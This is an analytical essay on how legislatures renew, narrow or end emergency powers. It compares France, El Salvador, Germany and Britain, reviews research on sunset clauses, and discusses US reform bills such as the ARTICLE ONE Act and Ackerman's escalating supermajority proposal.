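The French government declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. Under a 1955 law, the emergency could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. Extending it required an act of parliament, which had to set a new end date and which members could amend. The emergency allowed officials to search homes without a judge's warrant and to place people they considered a threat under house arrest.

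France's parliament extended the emergency six times. In the National Assembly, which had 577 seats, the first extension passed by 551 to 6. The second, in February 2016, passed by 212 to 31, and the third, that May, by 46 to 20. Fewer than one deputy in eight took part in the third vote. Yet that extension was the most limited of the six, lasting only two months and leaving out the power to search homes.

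President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week the National Assembly voted 489 to 26 for a six-month extension, which restored the emergency search power. Two more extensions followed.

The French votes were more than routine, because the terms changed and the emergency nearly ended. Deputies were also well informed, because the Assembly's law committee monitored how officials used the powers. Its chairman, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, concluded in January 2016 that the powers had already produced most of their benefit. The Assembly still extended the emergency for another three months, when the attacks were recent and few deputies wanted to be responsible for ending it.

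Emmanuel Macron's government let France's state of emergency end on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, a new law had put versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. It let officials set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes. The safeguards were stronger than under the emergency. For example, a judge had to approve each search, and suspects could move around at least their own municipality. Parliament set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021.

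### El Salvador's monthly extensions

El Salvador's constitution limits a state of exception to 30 days, but the Legislative Assembly can renew it if the circumstances that caused it continue. The assembly approved the current one on 27 March 2022, after a surge of killings left more than 80 people dead. Amaya's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* reports that journalists have linked the killings to the breakdown of a secret truce between the government and the gangs. The state of exception suspends detainees' right to a defence, the privacy of communications, and the 72-hour limit on holding people before they see a judge.

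On 24 November 2026 El Salvador's assembly approved the 57th extension of the state of exception by 57 votes to 1, with two members absent. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the leader of the ruling party's deputies asked for a vote without the usual preliminary steps. The previous extension also received 57 votes, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026).

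Support was lower in early 2023, when 67 of 84 deputies voted for the eleventh extension, according to Centroamérica360's *El Salvador prorroga régimen de excepción por décima primera vez*. The share in favour has since risen from 80 to 95 percent. But the assembly shrank to 60 seats before the 2024 election, which left the opposition with only three, so the rise does not mean that the government won over its critics.

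According to the decree for the latest extension, 93,694 people have been detained since 2022 and more than 12,500 convicted, Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026) reports. Human rights groups give similar figures for detentions. In its statement *Four Years of Ongoing Human Rights Violations in El Salvador* (2026), the Washington research and advocacy group WOLA counted more than 91,000 by March.

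The dispute is about how El Salvador has treated people detained under its state of exception. Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, reported at least 592 deaths in state custody and said 94 percent of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member, according to Amaya. In May, The Tico Times' *El Salvador Extends State of Exception for 51st Time* (2026) reported an estimated 500 deaths and about 6,400 human rights complaints. The government rejects the allegations of abuse and defends the policy as necessary for public safety.

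The policy's supporters can point to a fall in gang violence. Even *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which accuses the authorities of torture and mass arbitrary detention, says that this violence has "markedly declined". Official figures show no homicides on 1,263 days of the state of exception, about three in four.

These figures are the best argument for the crackdown, but they make it harder to claim that the emergency of March 2022 continues. The government now cites extortion, encrypted messages from gang members abroad and attempts to recruit children. These are serious crimes, but most countries handle them under ordinary criminal law. The monthly vote lets deputies ask why El Salvador cannot do the same, but they are unlikely to get an answer because the government controls the assembly and the debate skips the usual procedure.

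### Why Germany's emergency ended

On 25 March 2020 the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, declared an "epidemic situation of national importance". The declaration let the federal health minister issue some orders without the usual consent of the states, and later became the legal basis for many of the states' own restrictions. It had no expiry date at first, but from March 2021 it would lapse unless the Bundestag confirmed it every three months.

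The Bundestag confirmed the declaration four times. The last vote, in August 2021, passed by 325 to 253, a much narrower margin than in the British or Salvadoran votes. After the September election, the three parties negotiating to form a government decided not to confirm the declaration again, and it lapsed on 25 November.

A week earlier, these parties had passed replacement rules by 398 to 254. The states could still require masks, distancing and proof of vaccination or a negative test, but they could no longer impose curfews or general closures of schools and shops. The new rules were due to expire in March 2022.

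DCAF's *Sunset provision prevents abuse of power in the context of emergency legislation*, a short note from a Geneva centre for security governance, says that a sunset provision lets members of parliament restrict and evaluate emergency measures. The note places the German provision in the constitution, but the three-month limit was in the infection protection law, which an ordinary majority could have changed. The limit mattered because the incoming coalition could simply let the deadline pass instead of having to repeal anything.

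The election had produced a majority for a different policy, including the Free Democrats, who had long opposed the declaration. A lapse was also easier to accept because the replacement rules kept the measures that most people still wanted. In El Salvador no such majority existed, and the government offered deputies no narrower law as an alternative. Vaccination was another reason for the change in Germany, though a less clear one than it had seemed in October. Infections were at a record level when the declaration lapsed, and in December parliament let the states close restaurants and ban events again. The German parliament therefore chose to end a broad emergency power before the danger had passed.

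### Whether debate shrinks with each renewal

Repeated renewals do not always attract less attention each time. British debates on the Prevention of Terrorism Acts shrank at first, from about 80 columns of Hansard in 1975 to about 20 in 1982, but the 1995 debate filled 50. In the 1996 debate, the Speaker limited backbench speeches to ten minutes, according to Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (1996). This suggests that many MPs wanted to speak.

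Attention in other parliaments also tended to fade while nothing new happened and to return after an attack or a political quarrel. The second debate on the Coronavirus Act, after a winter of lockdowns, was more than twice as long as the first. The number of French deputies voting fell from 557 to 66 in six months, then rose to 515 after the attack in Nice. More frequent votes make it more likely that one will fall soon after such an event, but the French case suggests that legislators may then be more inclined to extend a power than to question it.

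### From temporary powers to permanent law

Britain and France both kept emergency powers after the requirement for parliament to renew them ended. Similarly, the US Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent in 2006.

There is a respectable argument for making emergency powers permanent. Colville thought it foolish to pretend that terrorism would not threaten Western countries for the foreseeable future, and it is more honest to make a law permanent than to call it temporary for 25 years. Parliament also has to pass a permanent law as a bill, so members can amend each clause instead of voting on a single order. France's requirement for a judge's approval shows that permanent powers can be milder than temporary ones.

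Hattersley objected in 1988 that Parliament would not have passed the 1974 Act if MPs had expected it to become permanent. They had accepted detention without charge as a response to one terrible month. Making a power permanent also means that later parliaments no longer have to defend it to keep it. Exclusion, for example, might have lasted longer if Colville's other advice, on permanence, had applied to it.

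How legislators judge a new law also depends on what they compare it with. The French law of 2017 greatly expanded official power compared with the law before November 2015. After two years of emergency, however, it looked like a return to moderation, because it replaced house arrest with milder restrictions and put judges in charge of searches. Even a temporary measure that ends on time can change what seems normal and so make its replacement easier to pass.

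### Telling consent from habit

Governments answer such criticism by pointing to the renewal votes. Whitelaw told MPs in 1982 that every Home Secretary since 1974, Labour and Conservative, had found the powers necessary. El Salvador's government can also point to the 2024 election, in which President Nayib Bukele was re-elected with about 85 percent of the vote. A majority that could have ended a power but chose not to has in a real sense consented to it.

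In Britain, positions often depended on who was in office. Labour introduced the powers in 1974, opposed them from 1982 while out of office, and renewed them after returning to government in 1997. One explanation is that ministers saw secret intelligence that convinced them. Another is that people who hold a power like to keep it. Colville provides the best evidence for choosing between these explanations, because he could see the intelligence but did not hold the power. He endorsed the core powers and advised against exclusion, so Parliament's consent to the core powers looks well founded, but its yearly renewal of exclusion looks more like deference to ministers.

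Legislators' consent should also respond to events. If they are weighing a power against a threat, a large fall in the threat should lead them to shorten the next extension, narrow its terms or at least give it fewer votes. The French extension of May 2016 meets this test because it was shorter and dropped the search power. The Salvadoran extensions meet it less well. The Tico Times reported that the 51st left the rules unchanged, although homicides had fallen enormously since the first.

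It would also help if governments said in advance what would count as the end of the emergency. Deputies could then judge each renewal request against that standard, and refusing one would not have to mean they were soft on crime or terrorism. El Salvador's government has set no such standard. According to the decree itself, about 81,000 of the people detained had not been convicted by November 2026. A legislature reviewing the power would want to know how many of them the state still expected to try.

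## Experiments and counts: what sunset clauses change

The history of a power with an expiry date cannot show what would have happened to the same power without one. Researchers have therefore run a survey experiment, counted the agencies that US states closed after reviewing them, and compared states with and without sunset laws. In the experiment, sunset clauses won over some opponents of conservative bills but not opponents of liberal ones. In ten of the eleven states in the fullest recent count, legislatures closed about one in nine of the agencies they reviewed. None of this research isolates the effect of an expiry date on an emergency power.

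### A randomized test of support for new laws

In autumn 2019, the law professors Underhill and Ayres recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants earned three dollars for a survey that took about 15 minutes. Fifty-two percent were liberal, 34 percent were conservative, and 77 percent had a four-year degree, so they were better educated than the general public.

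Each person read about one bill before Congress. It aimed either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Its content leaned liberal, conservative or neither.

| Political leaning | Overdose bill | Medicaid bill |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Legal places to take drugs, with medical help available | More generous benefits for more people, including some undocumented migrants |
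| Neutral | Overdose training for police and paramedics | More information for patients about their benefits |
| Conservative | Heavier criminal penalties for possessing drugs | A requirement that many patients work or volunteer |

Some bills had no sunset clause. Others had a standard clause, under which the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest had a conditional clause, under which the law would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned participants to the 18 possible combinations, about 91 to each, so differences in average support between the groups should come from the bills or from chance.

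The main outcome was support for the bill on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also rated the bill's fairness, its likely effects, the evidence behind it, its sponsors' good faith and its chances of passing. They then estimated how likely Congress would be to keep the law if it failed.

Neither clause measurably changed average support. The standard clause lowered it by 0.003 points and the conditional clause raised it by 0.056, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The results changed when Underhill and Ayres separated participants by their politics.

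| Average support (1 to 7) | No sunset | Standard | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative bills | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal bills | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal bills | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative bills | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals were less hostile to conservative bills that had a sunset clause, but conservatives were no less hostile to liberal bills that had one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises. They argue that if legislators behave the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses could gradually make the law more conservative. They say the Patriot Act fits this pattern but the assault weapons ban does not.

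The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the article's title, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, suggests. With the results for the two clauses combined, liberals' support for the other side's bills rose by about 0.6 points and conservatives' fell by about 0.1. But based on the published averages and standard errors, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve if the two groups responded alike. Only about 60 conservatives rated the liberal bills under each condition. Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that the study lacked full statistical power for subgroups, and they did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

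Conservatives also supported conservative bills more when the bills had a sunset clause, and the increase was almost as large as it was among liberals. The clauses may therefore have made those bills more attractive to everyone, rather than leading either side to compromise.

Underhill and Ayres looked for explanations after seeing the results. Liberals cared slightly more about the bills' goals, trusted science more and were more likely to live in a state controlled by the other party, but none of these differences accounted for the pattern. Expectations about renewal are a more promising explanation, because people who expect Congress to renew a law anyway have little reason to be reassured by an expiry date. Among people whose bill had a sunset clause, conservatives rated the likelihood that Congress would keep a failed law at 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.93 for liberals.

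### Disciplining and signalling

A sunset clause can change support for a law in two ways, according to Underhill and Ayres. The disciplining effect is that opponents expect less harm from a law that may end in five years, and supporters expect less benefit. The signalling effect comes from what the clause suggests about the law or its sponsors. It may suggest that the sponsors are acting in good faith and are confident the law will pass a test, or that they expected trouble and had to offer a concession.

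If only the disciplining effect were at work, a clause would raise support among opponents and lower it among supporters. Liberals roughly followed this pattern, but conservatives liked conservative bills more with a clause. Across the whole sample, people thought a law with a standard clause was more likely to work. An expiry date five years away does little to make a law work in the meantime, so this looks more like a response to a signal. Still, participants thought Congress would be less likely to keep a failed law if it had either type of clause, and the disciplining effect depends on that belief.

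The experiment could not separate the two effects, because the same sentence in the bill produced both. In a follow-up, researchers could tell some participants that the sponsors had offered the clause and others that opponents had demanded it. The expiry date would be the same for everyone, so any difference in support would come from the signal.

### From survey participants to legislators

Underhill and Ayres expect legislators to reason much like other people, at least early in their careers, and suggest repeating the study with state legislators. But legislators have reasons to support or oppose a clause that survey participants lack. They trade votes, answer to party leaders and may have seen many renewals. Some use expiry dates to lower a bill's projected cost, as Republicans did with the 2017 tax cuts.

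The bills also dealt with health policy rather than emergency powers, and participants had not just lived through an attack. All the bills in the survey, with or without a sunset clause, were described as including research into whether they worked, so the results may understate the appeal of a conditional clause where nobody would otherwise evaluate the law. Most importantly, the experiment stopped at the first vote, so it provides no evidence about what legislators do five years later.

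An advantage of Fagan and Bilgel's count of bills is that it covers real decisions by Congress. In their statistical model, sunset clauses account for only part of the higher passage rate of bills with time limits. They estimate that adding a clause raises the chance of passage by about 60 percent if the bill has no other time limit, and by about 20 percent if it already has one. If these are relative increases, a permanent bill with a 5 percent chance would rise to 8 percent, still well short of the 13 percent for bills with time limits. The model also assumes that a clause makes a bill easier to pass, so it cannot test that assumption.

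### How a state reviews an agency

The US states offer far more cases for studying what happens at renewal. In 1976 Colorado passed the first law that made state bodies expire on a timetable unless the legislature renewed them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some version of this law by 1982. Totals vary with the definition of a sunset law. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, based on a 2023 survey, also has a category for states that only attach sunset clauses to selected programmes or laws.

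Texas has one of the best-known systems. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The agency evaluates itself.
2. Staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission independently analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state needs it.
3. The commission holds public hearings and gathers testimony.
4. It recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency.
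5. The legislature acts on the recommendation, or the agency ends automatically.

The commission reviewed 13 bodies in this way in 2024 and 2025. Elsewhere, agencies typically come up for review every four to twelve years. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, add that reviewers may interview board members, attend meetings and read complaint records. In Maryland, reviewers must also examine six years of revenue and spending, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions*.

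Unlike most sunset clauses on emergency powers, these laws provide for the review as well as the deadline, including staff to carry it out.

### What the reviews produced

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 (21 percent) of the bodies or laws under review. Ohio accounted for more than half of the reviews and three quarters of the terminations, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11 percent.

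| What the state reviews | States | Reviews | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies created by statute (Ohio) | 1 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| All agencies created by statute (other states) | 4 | 65 | 3 | 5% |
| Licensing and regulatory boards | 2 | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| A selected list of agencies and boards | 2 | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| Whatever the legislature chooses | 2 | 27 | 4 | 15% |

Outside Ohio, states that select what to review closed a larger share of agencies than states that review everything. This may only mean that the selective states pick agencies already in trouble. The numbers are small, and Texas accounted for all 14 closures in its group.

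The closure rate for agencies is 11 percent per review, but reviews come only every four to twelve years, so the annual rate is about 1 to 3 percent. By comparison, presidents have let roughly 1 percent of national emergencies lapse at each anniversary. Counting endings per vote therefore makes a power with frequent renewals look less likely to expire than one with rare renewals, even if both end at the same rate over time.

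Closures were most common in the early years. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) cites surveys that counted 271 closures by 1982 and just over 325 by January 1989, so the average fell from about 45 a year to fewer than ten. States may have closed the obviously useless bodies first, or agencies may have learned how to survive a review. Florida ended 90 bodies under its sunset law but created 104, so closures did not necessarily make government smaller.

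Many reviews led to changes rather than abolition. Baugus and Bose examined a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, in which legislatures renewed seven bodies with significant changes or recommendations, renewed five without any, abolished two and deferred one decision. Such results can be hard to classify. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair permanently with electric current, because there were too few practitioners to support it. The state then created a committee within the nursing board to regulate them. A count of closures would include this case, although the regulation continued.

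Baugus and Bose found only limited evidence for their initial suspicion that legislators used the reviews to extract donations and favours from the industries concerned. Of 25 states with available information, five gave the decision to a committee more partisan than the legislature, and four put legislative leaders on the committee.

They concluded that a sunset review mainly strengthens the legislature in bargaining with the governor. Once an agency exists, the governor runs it, and the legislature can pressure it mainly by threatening to cut its budget. That threat is hard to carry out when the agency belongs to a larger department, as it often does. An expiry date lets legislators threaten one agency at a time. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive. Texas made the threat believable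 by letting its dental board expire when the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

This theory fits the many reviews that ended in reform, but it is hard to test against the alternative that reviewers just found sensible improvements. It may also apply less well to surveillance or emergency powers, because legislators may fear the consequences of ending a security power even briefly, whereas a state can close a dental board and move its work elsewhere.

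### What reviews cost and why states stopped

Baugus and Bose estimate that a review can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. They cite a Nevada study that put the savings from Texas's reviews at about $784 million over 27 years, against costs of $28.6 million, or $27 saved for every dollar spent. Minnesota's ratio was 42 to one. These figures rely on official forecasts of what proposed laws would cost or save, not on later spending.

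South Carolina, by contrast, ended its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than the state gained from eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). In a 2001 survey described on the same page, 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried sunset reviews, but only 16 still held them.

Early opinion was more favourable. A survey by the campaign group Common Cause, preserved in the records of the Alaska Legislature, found that two thirds of respondents in states with sunset laws saw greater efficiency and accountability as main benefits. At least one state in six could document savings. But Common Cause had written the model law that most of these states followed, and the respondents were judging their own systems. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes a process that developed by trial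 and error and eventually became cost-effective.

By about 1990, twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The political scientist Richard Kearney, whose survey Underhill and Ayres quote, found that the states gave them up because of the cost and time, heavy lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Nearly all of these states had legislatures with little capacity for detailed reviews, according to Daniels. Members often worked part-time and had few professional staff. Sunset reviews therefore tended to fail where legislators were least able to check on agencies by other means.

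### Comparing states with and without sunset laws

The simplest way to measure the effect of sunset laws is to compare states that have them with states that don't. Jonathan Waller did this in a 2009 dissertation that Baugus and Bose discuss. States with sunset laws spent slightly less per person, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compared all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation. But voters who dislike regulation may elect legislators who both pass sunset laws and write fewer rules, so the legislators' preferences, rather than the sunset laws, may explain the difference.

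Earlier research that Daniels summarizes found sunset laws most often in states with less professional legislatures, little party conflict and large bureaucracies. His own tests of whether adopters were generally quick to take up new policies gave conflicting results. If less professional legislatures are more likely to adopt sunset laws and also struggle to control spending, that alone could make the laws look ineffective.

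A more ambitious method compares how states changed after adopting a sunset law with how states that had not adopted one changed over the same period. Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025) used versions of this method on data from 1963 to 2022. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports that adoption was associated with a rise of about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, in economic output per person within ten years.

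An effect that large is hard to believe, because it would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade from laws that mostly closed minor boards. Quandt, who works at an institute that supports sunset laws, reports that the estimate shrank meaningfully when he and Jones excluded states without good matches. A few unusual states probably raised the average. Alaska, for example, adopted its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

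Quandt also found that the gains faded after about five years, and suggests that early reviews cleared a backlog before the process became routine. The fall in closures during the 1980s is consistent with this. Tennessee gained an estimated $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* reports that the state's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. This system may be stronger, but one state's growth is weak evidence of that.

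### Counter-terrorism laws when the deadline arrives

Research on counter-terrorism laws mostly follows individual powers up to and past their expiry dates. John Finn's 2010 study asked whether sunset clauses improved democratic deliberation. According to Underhill and Ayres, he found a modest benefit. He also pointed out that sunset clauses sometimes don't require legislators to discuss renewal in public.

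Lauenroth favours expiry dates, while Molloy is wary of them. This kind of record cannot settle their disagreement, which depends on what would have happened without the clause.

Comparing temporary powers with permanent ones doesn't isolate the effect of a sunset clause, because legislators choose which powers will expire. When Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent in 2006, it kept an expiry date on Section 215, already one of the most disputed parts of the Act. Members might have debated Section 215 more than the permanent provisions even without an expiry date, so the clause may not account for all of the extra debate.

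The bias can also make sunset clauses look better at ending powers than they are. Legislators may attach them to powers they expect to need only briefly, such as those for a pandemic. Many of these powers would end soon even without a sunset clause.

Legislatures can also review a power without waiting for it to expire. The University of Birmingham lists committee inquiries, questions to ministers and debates on new bills among the ways the UK Parliament examines counter-terrorism law. If ministers narrow a power shortly before a renewal vote, a critical committee report may have influenced them more than the deadline did.

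### A design that would isolate the effect

Researchers can avoid comparing unlike powers by following the same power before and after it gains an expiry date. Germany's epidemic declaration gained a time limit, but vaccination and a change of parliamentary majority came in the same period, so the time limit alone cannot explain the outcome.

Random assignment would solve this problem. A state planning to review all its agencies over twelve years could draw lots for the order. Researchers could then compare the agencies due in the first few years with those due much later. The two groups would be alike on average except in how soon they faced expiry. The state would need to hold the draw well in advance, because an agency may start to improve as soon as it knows its date.

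Closures are too rare to be a good outcome measure for such a study. If an early deadline doubled an agency's chance of closing from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 agencies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Texas reviewed only 79 bodies between 2006 and 2013, so several states would have to take part, or researchers would have to measure more common results, such as changes in an agency's duties, spending or handling of complaints.

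A legislature is unlikely to let chance decide whether a surveillance power expires at all, but it might draw lots to give each of several powers in a bill a two-year or four-year term. Texas senators draw lots for terms of these lengths after redistricting. Each bill would contain few powers, so researchers would have to combine many bills, and they would learn only whether shorter terms work better than longer ones. But they could measure how often officials used each power, what the government disclosed before the vote and whether legislators changed the terms. These measures would distinguish a real decision from a routine renewal even if every power were renewed.

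## Rules designed to make renewal harder

Reformers have designed rules in response to failures they had already seen. Four of these rules would change who must approve a renewal, how many votes it needs, what legislators know before they vote, or what else is in the bill. Expiry dates could also be drawn by lot, but no legislature is known to have done this.

| Rule | Failure it targets | Where to find it |
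|---|---|---|
| Approval vote after 30 days | The president renews an emergency alone and can veto an attempt to end it | Bills in the US Congress |
| Larger majority for later extensions | The same majority renews a power out of habit | South Africa's constitution |
| Independent report before the vote | Legislators know only what the government tells them | Australia, for some counter-terrorism powers |
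| Separate vote, open to amendment | Leaders put the renewal in a bill that members can't refuse | France's state of emergency |

### Approval after 30 days

Since 2019, members of both US parties have proposed requiring Congress to approve national emergencies, so that a president could no longer keep one going by vetoing a resolution to end it, as Trump did twice that year. The newest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would still let the president declare an emergency alone but would require him to name the statutes he meant to use. After 30 days the emergency would end unless a joint resolution approving it had become law. An approved emergency would last a year from its declaration. To extend it each year, the president would have to issue a renewal order and get another resolution through Congress.

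The bill also limits delay. A committee would have ten days to report an approval resolution. The Senate could then spend up to four hours debating whether to take up the resolution and up to ten debating the resolution itself, so a filibuster couldn't block it. The House could debate it for up to two hours. If Congress could not physically meet, for example after an armed attack, the 30 days would start when it next convened.

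Members could amend the resolution only by removing a power from the president's list or putting one back. This would give them leverage they lack today. For example, if Congress approved an emergency but removed the power to move military construction money, a president who vetoed the resolution would lose the whole emergency when the 30 days ran out.

Each chamber could still change these procedures. House leaders used that power in 2025 to keep votes on tariff emergencies off the floor. If an emergency needed congressional approval to continue, blocking the vote would end it.

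A president who lost the vote might declare the emergency again, so the bill bars a new declaration "with respect to the same circumstances" for the rest of that president's term. The bill doesn't define the phrase, which is probably its weakest point. In early 2025 Trump issued separate emergency orders about the southern border, drug cartels, and the flow of drugs from Canada, Mexico and China. A president who had lost a vote on one of these could plausibly describe the next as different circumstances, and a court would have to decide whether he was right.

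The government can also do things in thirty days that are hard to reverse. The bill addresses spending by requiring the government to cancel contracts made under the emergency and return transferred funds that it has not yet committed. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog group, suggests going further by forbidding presidents to use an emergency to pay for anything Congress has refused to fund. That rule would have applied to the border wall from the first day of the 2019 emergency.

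### What the exemption removes

The approval rule would not apply to emergencies that use only IEEPA, the economic powers law behind most sanctions. These would stay under the present system of yearly notices and vetoes. If the president combined IEEPA with another emergency power, he would need approval.

*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) cites a Senate committee's report on an earlier version of the bill. The rule would have exempted 31 of the 34 emergencies then in effect, or 91 percent. Based on the Brennan Center's figures for June 2026, it would exempt up to 48 of 51.

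Most of the long-running emergencies that critics complain about would therefore continue as before. Representative Steve Cohen, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for it by saying that an emergency from the Carter administration should not still be in effect. The only Carter emergency still in effect is the Iran emergency of 1979, a sanctions emergency that the bill would probably not affect. The bill would probably also not have applied to the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs.

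The Senate committee wanted to preserve the president's flexibility in using sanctions. The exemption is also practical. An approval resolution can cover only one declaration or order, so without the exemption Congress would have to pass about 50 a year. Debating them would take 714 hours if senators used all the time allowed. Most resolutions would need far less, but votes on dozens of sanctions programmes would tend to become routine, which the bill is meant to prevent.

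The U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024) shows how hard it is to apply renewal votes to sanctions emergencies. As introduced in May 2024, it had no exemption for them, ended every emergency after five years and required Congress to approve each one every 90 days, which would mean more than 200 resolutions a year for 51 emergencies. The committee's version that December moved to yearly approval, dropped the five-year limit and added the exemption. It kept the ban on tariffs under IEEPA but replaced a complete ban on using that law's powers against Americans with a right to a hearing and judicial review. These protections may matter more to the people affected than a yearly vote would. The New York City Bar Association's *Report Urging the Senate to Revise National Emergencies Act* supports the ARTICLE ONE Act but recommends that Congress revisit the exemption.

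### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The 2019 version had 18 Republican cosponsors, and its Senate committee approved it by voice vote. Fifteen senators asked their leaders for a floor vote on it. A House committee approved a later version in September 2024. A Senate committee sent the REPUBLIC Act to the full Senate on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

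In January 2025 Senator Rand Paul offered the REPUBLIC Act as an amendment to an unrelated immigration bill, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Congress.wiki also lists the act as part of a broader House bill on federal spending. Another proposal, which would require a vote after 30 days and then let an approved emergency run for two years, is in a subcommittee, according to PolicySoup's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025). Cohen and the Republican Chip Roy introduced the newest version of the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

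After the midterm elections, Somin (2026) urged Congress in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* to use the opportunity to limit presidents. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes his proposal as short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges. Stronger judicial review would help with disputes over redeclaring emergencies. But any of these bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which makes it hard to pass while the president who would lose power is in office.

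### Majorities that rise with each extension

An approval rule changes little if the same majority votes yes every time. Aftergood reports that in 2019 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, expected legislators to approve most emergency declarations. It also expected that presidents might make fewer declarations or end them sooner. In Britain and El Salvador, government majorities have renewed powers for years under similar rules.

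In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" that would require increasingly large legislative majorities to extend emergency powers. He expected terrorist attacks to recur and feared that each would add more permanent restrictions. Under his proposal, the president could use emergency powers for a week or two after a major attack while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue them for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

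South Africa's 1996 constitution already had a milder version. Section 37, reprinted in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*, limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60 percent. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote, and courts can rule on whether a declaration or extension is valid.

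In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, an emergency declared on 1 January starts with 75 supporters. It loses two on the first of each month from February to November, and support then stays at 55. In this example, each extension runs for the longest time allowed, the legislature is already sitting, and Ackerman's periods are all two months.

| Rule | Date of vote (supporters / votes needed) | Emergency ends |
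|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, as in the ARTICLE ONE Act | 31 January (75 / 51), next 1 January (55 / 51) | It continues |
| South Africa's section 37 | 22 January (75 / 51), 22 April (69 / 60), 22 July (63 / 60), 22 October (57 / 60) | 22 October |
| Ackerman's proposal | 8 January (75 / 51), 8 March (71 / 60), 8 May (67 / 70) | 8 May |

Under Ackerman's rule the emergency ends in May, although two thirds of the members still support it. If all 75 original supporters had stayed, it would have lasted only until 8 July, when the requirement reaches 80. South Africa's rule would have let those 75 continue it indefinitely. Ackerman's rule in effect limits an emergency to about six months unless support is nearly unanimous, while section 37 requires the government to keep somewhat more than a bare majority.

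Actual votes show how the thresholds might work, although attendance and bargaining would have been different under another rule. France's third extension, in May 2016, passed by 46 to 20, or 69.7 percent of the votes cast, which is one vote short of the 70 percent Ackerman would require at that stage. The emergency would have ended before the Nice attack in July, and the government would have had to declare a new one. Germany's last confirmation of its epidemic declaration got 56 percent, so a 60 percent rule would have ended the declaration before an election changed the majority.

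A required percentage is harder to reach if it is a share of all members rather than of votes cast. France's second extension received 87 percent of the votes cast, but these equaled only 37 percent of the Assembly's seats. South Africa counts all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against, and a government cannot renew an emergency in a nearly empty chamber.

In El Salvador, 67 of 84 deputies voted for the extension in early 2023, one vote short of 80 percent. After the 2024 election, the government could reach 95 percent. A required majority that rises with each renewal protects people only while somebody in the legislature is willing to speak for them. David Cole, a constitutional lawyer, made a related criticism of Ackerman's plan when it appeared. He thought legislators were a poor safeguard for unpopular suspects and trusted courts more.

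### When a minority can refuse

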